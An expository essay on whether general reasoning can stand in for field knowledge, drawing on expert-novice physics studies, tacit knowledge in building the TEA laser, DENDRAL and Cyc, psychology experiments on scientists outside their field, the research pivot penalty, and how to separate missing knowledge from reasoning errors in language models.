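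One of these problems shows why the organisation matters. A block of mass *M* falls from a height *h* onto a spring, and the question is how far the spring will compress at most. When Chi and colleagues asked a physicist who had taught mechanics how she would approach it, she thought of energy after reading only that the block was dropped. The energy that the block loses in falling ends up in the spring, so if *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *x* the greatest compression,

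$$Mg(h + x) = \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

An undergraduate with an A in mechanics thought of one formula for gravity and one for springs, noticed that both contained a force, and set them equal:

$$Mg = kx$$

This second equation gives the compression at which the block could rest on the spring, which is less than the greatest compression. If a 1-kilogram block drops 1 metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the right answer is about 37 centimetres and the undergraduate's is about 5. A good general reasoner might notice the mistake, because the undergraduate's answer doesn't depend on the height of the drop, but she would still need the idea of energy to correct it.

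Eight undergraduates and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard each physics problem was. The undergraduates circled nearly all the words that the graduate students did, but the graduate students inferred more from them. From a phrase such as "neglecting friction", they could conclude that no outside force acted, and so that momentum was conserved.

Wolf (2012) recounts in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* that the study led to many others and made it the standard view that novices sort problems by surface features and experts by principle. The study was small, though, and some of its later parts involved only two experts and two novices. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the sorting task with three whole classes, using some of the original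 problems, and their findings contrast with the original ones. Novices may also in fact know the types of problem. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2011) suggest in *Choosing the right solution approach* that novices may form too thin a picture of a particular problem to recognise its type.

The PhD students may also have been abler than the undergraduates, since physics departments select them. Chess studies separate knowledge from general ability more clearly. The National Academies report that a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could put 16 pieces back correctly, against 8 for a good player and 4 for a novice. When the pieces stood at random, each player could replace only two or three. Children of 10 and 11 who played chess also remembered more pieces than college students who didn't, although the students remembered more digits, so the children's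 advantage can hardly have come from better general memory. If knowledge of physics works in the same way, an expert's apparent quickness also comes partly from stored knowledge.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi proposed that people know more than they can put into words, and called such knowledge *tacit knowledge*. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance by steering towards the side on which she is falling, and Polanyi worked out the rule she follows: for a given lean, the curvature of her turn must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not enable anyone to ride.

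Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, looked for the same thing in physics. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. The laser needs an even electric discharge, but current through gas at that pressure tends to concentrate in an arc. The laboratory prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins located seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build such a laser. He interviewed their members and members of the North American laboratories they had learned from.

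The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone from one. Many failed after the first visit and had to ask again. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins adds that nobody succeeded whose only informant was a "middle man".

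In Physics Today's *Q&A*, he gave an example of what the papers left out. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. That lead would be too long, so its inductance, or opposition to changes in current, would be too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laser saw a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. Builders could be careless about the exact shape of the electrodes. One laboratory could not machine them to the shape that the equations required, but another had filed them roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

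These failures are weaker evidence for Polanyi's idea than they may seem. "Keep the capacitor lead short" is only five words, so this knowledge could have been written down but wasn't. Collins also found that some scientists held things back. The early articles served mainly to establish who had built the laser first, and hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build the laser from it. Even so, the laboratory's members began by telephoning its authors, and then decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

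Details the builders had not noticed are a harder problem than details they withheld. They did not understand their device well enough to say which details mattered, and one of them had four contradictory theories of how it worked. People can't explain in an article what they don't know they are doing. The Canadians had nobody to learn from, and built the first TEA laser by trial and error after others had assured them that it could not work. So people can acquire this sort of knowledge without a teacher, but they need a laboratory to experiment in.

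Physicists in Moscow measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, which mattered for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but laboratories in the West could not repeat the result for about twenty years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread lubricated with pig grease, and exactly how they did so was too subtle to describe. A group from Glasgow succeeded only after it and the Moscow team had visited each other. Distrust also played a part, since many in the West doubted the measurements. The *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) calls the significance of tacit knowledge moot.

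Collins later went further, locating much tacit knowledge in societies and describing individuals as parasites that feed on it, according to Taber's (2013) review of his 2010 book. If Collins is right, newcomers can acquire this knowledge only by joining a community of scientists, not by reading or practising alone. The TEA laser doesn't settle whether he is right, because the first people to build one had no community that knew how. Experimenters have since begun to test how far advice from AI models helps novices with laboratory work.

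### Why the sciences may differ

The capacitor lead is also relevant to the common belief, which has a good deal of truth in it, that anyone who knows a few laws of physics can work out the rest. The language student could use Newton's laws and some calculus to derive the path of a thrown ball, the swing of a pendulum and the orbit of a planet, looking up only a few numbers. But she could not use reasoning alone to find out how many chromosomes a human cell contains.

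In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Du attributes the difference to how far a subject can be compressed. Physicists can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure, without following its 10²⁵ molecules. A typical human cell contains roughly 10 billion protein molecules, which interact in between 130,000 and 650,000 distinct ways. A biologist cannot average over them, because a particular molecule may determine whether the cell becomes cancerous. Nobody has found a similarly short list of quantities that predicts how a cell will behave.

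Chemistry follows in principle from physics, and biology from chemistry, but Du notes that computers can solve the equations of quantum physics exactly only for some tens of atoms, and larger systems require cruder approximations. Some of biology also depends on accidents of history. All known organisms use nearly the same code to translate genes into proteins. Chemistry may have favoured some features of this code, but as far as anyone knows, a different one could have evolved. Someone who knew all of physics would still have to look at real organisms to learn the code.

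Experimental physics fits the contrast badly. The builders of the TEA laser knew the laws of electricity, and those laws explain their failure. The time a capacitor takes to discharge through a lead grows with the square root of the lead's inductance, so quadrupling the inductance doubles the length of the pulse and gives an arc more time to form. Any of the builders could have done this calculation, but they didn't know it was the one they needed. Physicists also have to measure the masses of the particles, since no accepted theory predicts them. And nobody gets Newton's laws by reasoning alone, as the curved paths that people drew for the ball leaving the tube show.

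Population genetics is an exception in the other direction, a branch of biology in which a great deal follows from a few assumptions. Suppose that a gene has two versions, one of them harmful, that the harmful version makes up a fraction *q* of all copies in the population, and that people mate at random with respect to the gene. A child receives two copies, so the chance that both are harmful is *q*², and the chance that exactly one is harmful is 2*q*(1 − *q*). If a disease requires two harmful copies and affects one birth in 10,000, then *q* is 1 in 100, and about one person in 50 carries a single harmful copy without being ill. The student could derive this in a few minutes from a description of how inheritance works, but only after other people had counted the births and discovered that the disease depends on one gene.

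The contrast therefore holds better between questions than between whole sciences. A person can answer more questions from a few laws in mechanics than in cell biology, where more questions require observations. A general reasoner who was missing some pieces of mechanics could probably rebuild many of them from the rest, but much less of cell biology. The role of laws in producing usable answers can also change. Du points out that for over 50 years forecasters predicted the weather by simulating the physics of the atmosphere, until in 2023 GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, did better by learning from weather records. Those records came in large part from the earlier physics-based models, so GraphCast used the theory without deriving anything from it.

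### Generality and knowledge in early AI

In the 1960s, AI researchers ran into the limits of reasoning without knowledge of a field. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s, a program meant to solve problems of any kind. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program compared the current state with the goal, found a difference, and looked up in a table which actions reduce that kind of difference. For someone who needs to get to an airport, the difference is distance, and the table might link distance to driving. If the car won't start, repairing it becomes a new goal.

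The method is general, but somebody had to supply the states, the actions and the table for each new kind of problem, and these were a large part of what there was to know about that kind of problem. Newell spent much of his later career on such limitations. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) traces this work through to Soar, a system he and his colleagues were still developing in his last decade as a basis for a general theory of the mind.

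At Stanford, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg chose a single problem from chemistry, which was to infer a molecule's structure from the output of a mass spectrometer. The spectrometer breaks up the molecules of a sample with a beam of electrons and records the weights of the fragments. *On Generality and Problem Solving* (Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, 1971) describes their program, DENDRAL. At first it used a very general method. One part listed every structure that the atoms could form, and another predicted the fragments that each structure would give, so that the program could compare the prediction with the data. This worked for small molecules, but larger ones had too many possible structures, and each took too long to test.

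The solution was to give DENDRAL the rules chemists use to read the data. One rule identifies ketones, compounds in which a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom sits between two other groups. The carbon and oxygen together weigh 28 units. The molecule can break on either side of them, and each break leaves a fragment made up of the carbon, the oxygen, and one of the groups. Because both fragments include the carbon and oxygen, their weights add up to the weight of the whole molecule plus 28. Butanone, a ketone that weighs 72, gives fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100. Its atoms could form 11 different structures, and with rules like this one DENDRAL proposed only the correct one.

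Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that, for a harder family of compounds, the specialised rules made DENDRAL up to 30,000 times faster than its most general methods did. But the rules helped only in the areas of chemistry for which someone had written them. DENDRAL matched the best human chemists on some families of molecules but performed "as a novice, or worse" in most of chemistry.

Feigenbaum concluded that knowledge was what gave such programs their power, and with Douglas Lenat he made this into a general thesis. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), a system performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it has of the domain. They called this the *knowledge principle*, and illustrated it with DENDRAL's search for the structure of a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom:

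| Information added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

First principles removed only about a sixth of the structures that remained at that stage. In the last row, the program received new data as well as new rules, because nuclear magnetic resonance is a second way of measuring the sample. The 1971 paper made this clear, and noted that human experts could do no better than DENDRAL with the mass spectrum alone. The table shows that knowledge of chemistry is needed to use the measurements, but not that this knowledge alone eliminated the structures.

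Many of the rules also came from theory. Feigenbaum and colleagues described them as knowledge they had turned from "first principles" into "cookbook recipes". A general reasoner who knew the theory could work them out again, given enough time, so part of field knowledge is stored reasoning. Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted this, but argued that working things out again takes much more work than storing the result. A biochemist who designs drugs could in principle start from Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but in practice relies on rough rules because the calculation would take far too long.

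Lenat and Feigenbaum's title refers to three thresholds of knowledge. Below the first, a system does not know enough even to state the problem properly. Between the first and the second, each new piece of knowledge helps more than the one before, until the system is as good as an ordinary practitioner. Beyond the second, more knowledge helps mainly with rare cases, and at the third the system can handle nearly all of these. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 if–then rules were enough to reach the second threshold for many practical tasks.

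By then, businesses and laboratories had built thousands of such *expert systems*. They worked well within their subjects but were useless just outside them. Lenat and Feigenbaum suggested that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty car had measles. They thought that people avoid such mistakes by falling back on more general knowledge and on comparisons with distant subjects. A system would therefore need common sense as well as knowledge of its field, including the things people assume everyone else knows. Lenat had begun writing this common sense down by hand in 1984, in a system called Cyc. He and Feigenbaum expected that fewer than a million entries would make a significant difference, and that writing them would take ten years, about 200 person-years of labour and $50 million. After that, they expected the system to learn faster by reading.

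Cyc took far longer and never reached the goal. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence in the result. Cyc's paying customers included the CIA and Goldman Sachs, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. The Cleveland Clinic used it to help find patients for clinical studies, but MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that new information had to be added first, so three decades of common sense had not replaced knowledge of the field. Still, the AI researcher Ken Forbus, quoted in Marcus's *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* (2023), considers Cyc the first demonstration that hand-written logic can capture a significant part of common sense.

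Large neural networks have acquired common sense and a great deal of science by training on text. Lenat and Feigenbaum were therefore wrong to think that learning would not be an effective way for a machine to build up its first large stock of knowledge, and that people would have to write it piece by piece. They had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among their colleagues' vain hopes. The networks' success supports the claim that a capable system needs broad knowledge, and it removes the main reason to expect that people would have to enter each science by hand.

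### A toy model

A simple calculation shows why gaps in knowledge can matter so much, even to a mind that reasons well. Suppose that a task requires *n* separate pieces of knowledge, that a system has each of them with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that it reasons soundly throughout with probability *r*. It succeeds only if it has every piece and reasons soundly, so

$$P(\text{success}) = r\,p^{\,n}$$

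In an invented example, a task requires ten pieces of knowledge, and a system reasons soundly 95 per cent of the time. If the system has each piece with probability 0.8, it succeeds in about 10 per cent of cases. If it has each piece with probability 0.98, it succeeds in about 78 per cent. Perfect reasoning would raise the first figure only to about 11 per cent. A system could therefore score 80 per cent on a test of single facts and fail at nearly all the work that requires combining them.

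Part of this result comes from how the model is set up, because knowledge enters the formula ten times and reasoning only once. If the task also took ten steps of reasoning, each sound with probability 0.95, all ten would be sound only about 60 per cent of the time, and better reasoning would help much more.

The assumption of independence is wrong in several ways, most of which make the model's predicted success rate too low. People learn a science in courses, so they tend to have either many of its pieces or few. In the extreme case, 80 per cent of systems would have all ten pieces and the other 20 per cent would have none. Each piece would still be present with probability 0.8, but the success rate would be 76 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Real knowledge lies between independence and this extreme, and is probably closer to the extreme when a few principles connect the facts, as they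 did for Chi's physicists.

A good reasoner can also work out some of what it lacks. If it could reconstruct half of its missing pieces, it would in effect have each piece with probability 0.9, and its success rate would rise from 10 to about 33 per cent. Such reconstruction should help more in mechanics than in cell biology. Also, not every missing piece causes failure, since a chemist who has forgotten one test can often use another. That may be why Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the benefit of new knowledge to level off beyond ordinary competence, whereas in the toy model each improvement in *p* is worth more than the last.

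The model overestimates how many people could do a task alone when it spans two specialities, because it multiplies the probabilities of knowing each one. Someone who has spent years on lasers has usually had less time for cell biology, so people who know one field well may be less likely than average to know the other.

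## Evidence from scientists working outside their field

Scientists working outside their field can still reason well, but much of what they know no longer helps, so psychologists have studied them to find out how far ability goes without field knowledge. In 1983, Voss, Tyler and Yengo asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise poor crop yields. Schunn and Anderson (1999), in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, recount that chemistry professors did no better than undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. Both groups immediately proposed long lists of concrete fixes. Political scientists, even those who specialised in other regions, first worked out what sort of problem it was, but only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument.

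The chemists may have had the right reasoning skills but known too little about Soviet farming to use them. In a 1993 experiment, Schraagen gave outsiders a problem closer to their own field. He asked psychologists to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. Professors from other areas of psychology worked as systematically as specialists in the senses, but other specialists rated the outsiders' designs much lower because they were logical but unlikely to work in practice.

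### The memory experiment

Schunn and Anderson wanted a problem that specialists had not solved but anyone could understand. They chose the *spacing effect*, which is that people remember material better if they spread their study over time than if they do it all at once. Participants had to find out which of two theories explained it, if either did. According to the *shifting context* theory, people link what they study to their surroundings and mood at the time. Spaced sessions take place in more varied contexts, so one of them is more likely to resemble the context of the test. According to the *frequency regularity* theory, the mind uses the gaps between past encounters with the material to estimate how long it will need the memory, and forgets more slowly when those gaps were long.

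Four of the participants were professors who studied memory. Six were professors of social or developmental psychology who had done little or no work on it. The two groups had published similar numbers of journal articles (41 and 36 on average), but the specialists averaged 20 publications on memory and the non-specialists 1.5. The other 30 participants were undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Schunn and Anderson divided them at the median score on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The 14 students above the median averaged 728 and the 16 below it averaged 586.

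Everyone worked in a computer-simulated laboratory for up to 40 minutes. They could vary six factors, such as the gap between study sessions, the delay before the test and whether the learners changed rooms. They predicted the result of each experiment, saw the outcome and then designed the next one. The outcomes came from a mathematical model in which changing context between study sessions had no effect, so the shifting context theory was wrong. Most of the outcomes fitted the other theory.

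| What participants did | Memory specialists | Other psychologists | Students with higher SAT | Students with lower SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned either theory while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Broke simple rules for choosing values (average of three rules) | 0% | 0% | 38% | 33% |
| Judged a theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Correctly reported the effects of single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
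| Ran an experiment in which nearly everyone, or nearly no one, remembered the words | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

Professors and students differed widely in every row except the last two, where the differences were not statistically significant. Students who ignored the theories tended to vary whatever came first on the screen, starting in the top left corner. One rule they broke was to choose values far enough apart for a difference to show. They also had trouble with *interactions*, where the effect of one variable depends on another. In the model, for instance, spacing mattered more when the test came later. Both groups of professors usually noticed such patterns and almost never reported one that wasn't there. The students reported so many false ones that, on balance, they could not tell real interactions from noise.

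The outside psychologists lost their advantage over the students when the task called for knowledge of memory research. The specialists knew that results often depend on the kind of memory test, so they were more likely to vary it. They also always chose study gaps and test delays of similar length, which was important under one of the theories, while members of every other group often did not. The outsiders did no better than the students on three such measures combined, although they did as well as the specialists on ten measures of general skill combined.

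In Schunn and Anderson's study, all four specialists discovered that the shifting context theory was wrong, but most people in the other groups did not. The specialists also needed fewer experiments, an average of 2.8 against 4.8 for the other psychologists, because they could handle more complicated ones. Schunn and Anderson had chosen the problem for its lack of jargon, explained both theories in advance, and listed the relevant variables on the screen. An outsider who had to find the theories and variables herself would presumably have done even worse.

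The experiment included only ten professors, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups of professors. Schunn and Anderson knew this and reported even weak signs of a difference, using a threshold that chance alone would pass one time in five. The evidence for a gap between professors and students is much stronger, because the gap was large and appeared on many measures.

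### General research skills

The skills that the outside psychologists shared with the specialists are *general research skills*, which are learned and useful in many sciences. They are not knowledge of memory research, because people who had never worked on memory had them. Nor do they come with general ability, since most of the students were bright and had taken six or seven science courses, counting those at school, without acquiring them. Someone can therefore be a poor physicist for lack of general ability, knowledge of physics or research experience, and the remedy is different in each case.

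Professors are also a highly selected group, and may just be cleverer than undergraduates. Schunn and Anderson split the students by SAT score to test this. On the ten general skills combined, the higher-scoring students did very slightly better than the rest, although their mathematics scores were 142 points higher. If ability explained the professors' lead, the two groups of students should have differed clearly as well.

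Some individual skills did not follow the pattern in the combined score, however. Ten times as many higher-scoring as lower-scoring students mentioned the theories while designing experiments, and the higher-scoring students were about as good as the professors at keeping other settings constant from one experiment to the next. Abler people may pick up some research skills sooner, or work them out on the spot. But more of the higher-scoring students were studying engineering, computing or mathematics, so their courses could be part of the reason.

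If these skills are learned, courses in research methods are an obvious place to learn them. Schunn and Anderson, in *Acquiring Expertise in Science*, gave the same memory problem to 22 psychology students who had not yet taken such a course and 41 who had just finished one. The comparison was unusually clean because a shortage of places kept second-year students out of the courses, which all of them would have to take later. The courses did not explicitly teach many of the skills, and even the most basic ones improved only modestly. Years of doing research are therefore the most likely source, although the researchers did not follow individual students to see when they acquired the skills.

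Schunn and Anderson also concluded that if scientists rely on many skills that are not specific to a field, fairly general AI programs could automate significant parts of scientific reasoning. The hard part would be supplying such a program with knowledge of which variables are worth varying.

### The follow-up with biologists

All ten professors were psychologists, which weakens the claim that their skills were general. A social psychologist who sees a memory experiment recognises it as psychology and knows what to do. Harrison and Schunn (2004) pointed out in *The transfer of logically general scientific reasoning skills* that this recognition could have prompted the professors to use methods they would not have thought of in a less familiar subject.

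They therefore recruited 11 graduate students in biology, 17 in industrial and organisational psychology, and 33 undergraduates, and gave everyone two problems with the same underlying structure. In the biology problem, participants investigated how six properties of water, such as temperature and acidity, affected a bacterium that gives fish open sores. In the psychology problem, they investigated how six characteristics of managers affected the objectivity of their employee appraisals. Each graduate student therefore worked on one problem in their own field and one outside it.

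The graduate students did about equally well in their own field and in the other field. They tried a wider range of values than the undergraduates, drew more accurate conclusions and took longer notes. They also came closer to changing one variable at a time, changing an average of 1.23 between experiments, compared with 1.42 for the undergraduates. In their own field, 46 per cent of the graduate students used their notes to keep track of hypotheses, compared with 36 per cent in the other field, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the undergraduates, 20 per cent did so. The graduate students scored higher on entrance tests, but those scores did not predict performance on any of the main measures.

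This largely answers the objection, at least for two sciences that both run controlled experiments. An astronomer, who cannot vary the temperature of a star, might share fewer of these skills. The experiment does not show that outsiders can manage without field knowledge, because such knowledge was of almost no use in these problems. The graduate students gained no detectable advantage from working in their own field, even when they interpreted the data. Harrison and Schunn had also altered two of the six variables in each problem so that they behaved unexpectedly, which would have made expertise even less useful. In the Soviet farming problem, where field knowledge mattered a great deal, trained scientists from other fields had performed like undergraduates.

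### Transfer between distant skills

It is somewhat surprising that research skills carried over from biology to psychology, because psychologists have usually found it hard to produce *transfer*, the use in one field of what was learned in another. When two problems have the same structure but look different, people tend not to notice the similarity unless someone points it out.

Training one skill does not seem to strengthen the mind in general either. In meta-analyses, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled the results of many experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises. The training improved performance on tasks close to the ones people had practised. Average gains in more distant skills, such as mathematics and reasoning, were small, and they shrank towards zero in the better-designed studies, where the comparison group also took up a new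 activity.

The old theory of *identical elements*, which Anderson had developed with Mark Singley, reconciles these findings with the success of the biologists. It holds that a skill learned in one task transfers to another only to the extent that both tasks use it. Changing one variable at a time is the same step whether the subject is bacteria or managers, but chess and fractions have hardly any steps in common. So the graduate students did well outside their fields because the new problem required skills they already had. They would have failed at a problem that required different skills, however much biology they had studied.

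Schunn and Anderson acknowledged a gap in the theory. Some skills look general but depend on knowledge of a field. For example, "investigate anything surprising" is good advice in every science, but scientists need to know what normally happens in a field to recognize a surprising result.

### The pivot penalty

Experiments that last 40 minutes leave out most of what a scientist does. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead looked at careers, studying how the influence of scientists' work changes when they move away from their earlier research. According to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*, the data include more than 25 million papers published from 1970 to 2015, in 154 fields, and 1.7 million American patents.

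They measured the size of a move, or *pivot*, by the journals a paper cites. For each author, they counted how often the work of the previous three years cited each journal, and did the same for the new paper. If *R* is the list of counts for the earlier work and *N* the list for the new paper, the pivot is

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{N \cdot R}{\lVert N\rVert\,\lVert R\rVert}$$

The fraction measures how similar the proportions in the two lists are. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose a physicist's earlier papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and her new paper cites B four times and a biology journal three times. The top of the fraction is 40 × 4 = 160 and the bottom is 50 × 5 = 250, so the fraction is 0.64 and the pivot is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Hill and colleagues used the official codes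 for fields of technology instead of journals for patents, which seldom cite journals.

In a study of researchers' pivots away from their earlier work, a paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. The share of hits fell steadily as pivots grew, from 7.4 per cent of papers with the smallest pivots to 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. A preprint of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), gives corresponding figures of 8.0 and 3.8 per cent for patents. It also reports that larger pivots went with lower impact in 93 per cent of scientific fields, and that the penalty has grown over five decades, as one would expect if each field now requires more knowledge.

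Some of this gap could arise because weaker scientists change direction more often, so Hill and colleagues also compared each scientist's papers with one another. Papers with the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the scientist's other work, and those with the largest were 1.8 points less likely. This comparison is the most useful one for separating ability from knowledge. A person's general ability hardly changes between one paper and the next, so something else must account for the fall in hit rate.

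The COVID-19 pandemic drew many scientists into a new subject at once. By the preprint's measure, half of the COVID-19 papers published in 2020 had pivots above 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers. Hill and colleagues compared 83,000 papers on the disease with 2.63 million others. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, as expected for work on an urgent problem, but they had less impact the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. The penalty also appeared when scientists moved because earlier findings in their area had proved unreliable. These cases matter because the moves were prompted by outside events and not just by boredom or failure.

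### Rival explanations

The penalty may reflect a newcomer's lack of reputation as well as her lack of knowledge, since scientists cite people they have heard of. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal at around the same time, so that the readers were much the same. The penalty was about 28 per cent less steep in this comparison, so reputation and audience seem to explain part of it, but not most. The penalty was also strong among scientists at the very start of their careers, who had little reputation to lose.

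Citations are a doubtful measure of quality because they partly track fashion, but the same pattern appears in measures that don't depend on other scientists' citations. The change in a company's share price when it receives a patent gives a rough estimate of what investors think the invention is worth, and that estimate was 29 per cent lower for the largest pivots than for the smallest. Later patents were also 43 per cent less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots.

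An opinion piece in Undark (2025) blames scientists' weaker work outside their field on the incentives of science, which its author thinks punish people for changing fields. Those incentives may well discourage scientists from moving, and from taking the time to learn a new field properly when they do. They less obviously explain why investors would put a lower value on a patent in a field new to its inventor.

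The contents of the papers provide some evidence that missing knowledge was the problem. Scientists who moved a long way were more likely to combine sources that are not usually combined, but their papers contained fewer of the standard combinations on which influential work in a field normally rests. The novelty did not produce a few exceptional successes either, since papers with large pivots were even scarcer among the top 1 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent.

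The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, asked an economist to assess the preprint. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the data but thought Hill and colleagues had paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator had three other concerns: that rewards might arrive later for work in a new area, that journals' preferences might have changed, and that journals are a questionable proxy for fields. The preprint's results partly address two of these, because the penalty remained when Hill and colleagues allowed different lengths of time for citations and when they measured distance by field. The criticism about benefits is still valid, because a physicist who moves into biology may write poorly cited papers and still bring a method that biologists use for decades.

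There is also direct evidence from people who change fields before starting a career. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American university, 38.5 per cent of them from people whose last degree was in another subject. Among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds, the average move lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent. Prejudice among admissions committees could explain this, but students who had made such a move and enrolled were also 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time than comparable students who had stayed in their field, which fits the idea that they had more to learn.

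Once enrolled, the outsiders published about as much as the other students and were cited about as often. If missing knowledge held them back, a few years of doctoral training may have been enough to supply it. This is uncertain, because the data come from one university and committees may have admitted only outsiders who had already taught themselves the subject. Still, it is consistent with what Dashun Wang, one of the leaders of the pivot study, told Physics World: changing direction carries a penalty "at least initially". The study measures a large pivot against a scientist's previous three years of work, so the penalty mostly applies to people who have recently entered a field.

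Scientists have been entering new fields more often since AI language models came into wide use. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and found that 35.5 per cent published in a field new to them in 2025, up from 30.4 per cent in 2022. One would expect such a rise if these models can supply some of the knowledge that newcomers lack. But the scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI writing were already more adventurous before 2023, and Zheng and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the change. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact of US Federal Research Funding* (2026) finds no link in American grant proposals between the use of language models and how far applicants strayed from their own recent proposals. The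 rise in moves also does not show whether changing fields has become less of a disadvantage.

### Mathematically gifted children

Hill and colleagues held general ability constant by comparing people with themselves, so their study could not show what it contributes and is not evidence that it matters little. Measuring its contribution requires comparing the later outcomes of people who differ in ability.

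The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow have long directed, began in 1971 and is due to run for 50 years. According to the review *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, it covers more than 5,000 people in five groups. Most of them took the SAT at about 12 or 13. Because the SAT is meant for students years older, it could separate the very able from the exceptionally able, who would all have got nearly everything right on a test for their own age.

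Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, followed 2,409 of these children, all from the top 1 per cent, for more than 25 years. They described each child by two numbers. *Level* is the sum of the mathematics and verbal scores, and *tilt* is the mathematics score minus the verbal score. As *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* illustrates, someone with 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal has the same tilt, 200, as someone with 500 and 300, but a far higher level.

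Even among these children, who were all in the top 1 per cent, a higher level of ability predicted greater creative achievement. Tilt predicted the field in which they achieved it. The review *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* reports that a tilt towards mathematics was associated with science and engineering degrees, patents and engineering jobs, and a verbal tilt with humanities degrees, books and journalism. Tilt is unrelated to *g*, the common factor in mental tests, so two children with the same general ability could end up in quite different fields.

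These results fit with the pivot penalty. The gifted children had 25 years to learn a field, and the abler ones presumably learned more in that time or did more with what they learned. A scientist who has just changed fields has not had that time to learn the new one. High ability at 13 predicted that a child would become good at some field, but the child still had to study it.

Tilt is harder to interpret. It may reflect a difference in aptitude, in which case some people would achieve less in the sciences than others with the same general ability, however long they studied. Or it may reflect what a child enjoyed and practised by the age of 12, as Cattell's idea that people invest their ability in particular subjects would suggest. A single test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Degrees in physics and biology also both count as science, so the categories are too broad to show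 whether the two subjects require different aptitudes.

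## Separating knowledge from reasoning in AI models' answers

Psychologists who watch a scientist work outside her field know roughly what she has studied, but nobody has a similar record for a language model, which was trained on more text than any person could list. Often the only evidence of what knowledge the model has is whether its answers are right.

Suppose a model has to work out how many grams of oxygen come from heating 49 grams of potassium chlorate. One mole of the compound (a fixed, very large number of units) weighs 122.5 grams, so 49 grams is 0.4 moles. Every two units release three molecules of oxygen, so the reaction produces 0.6 moles of oxygen, or 19.2 grams. A model that answers 12.8 grams has counted only one molecule of oxygen per unit. It may never have learned the two-to-three ratio, it may have known the ratio but skipped a multiplication, or it may have learned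 the ratio in training but failed to recall it at that moment. All three errors give the same answer, but only in the first case does the model lack the knowledge, like the language student who has never taken physics.

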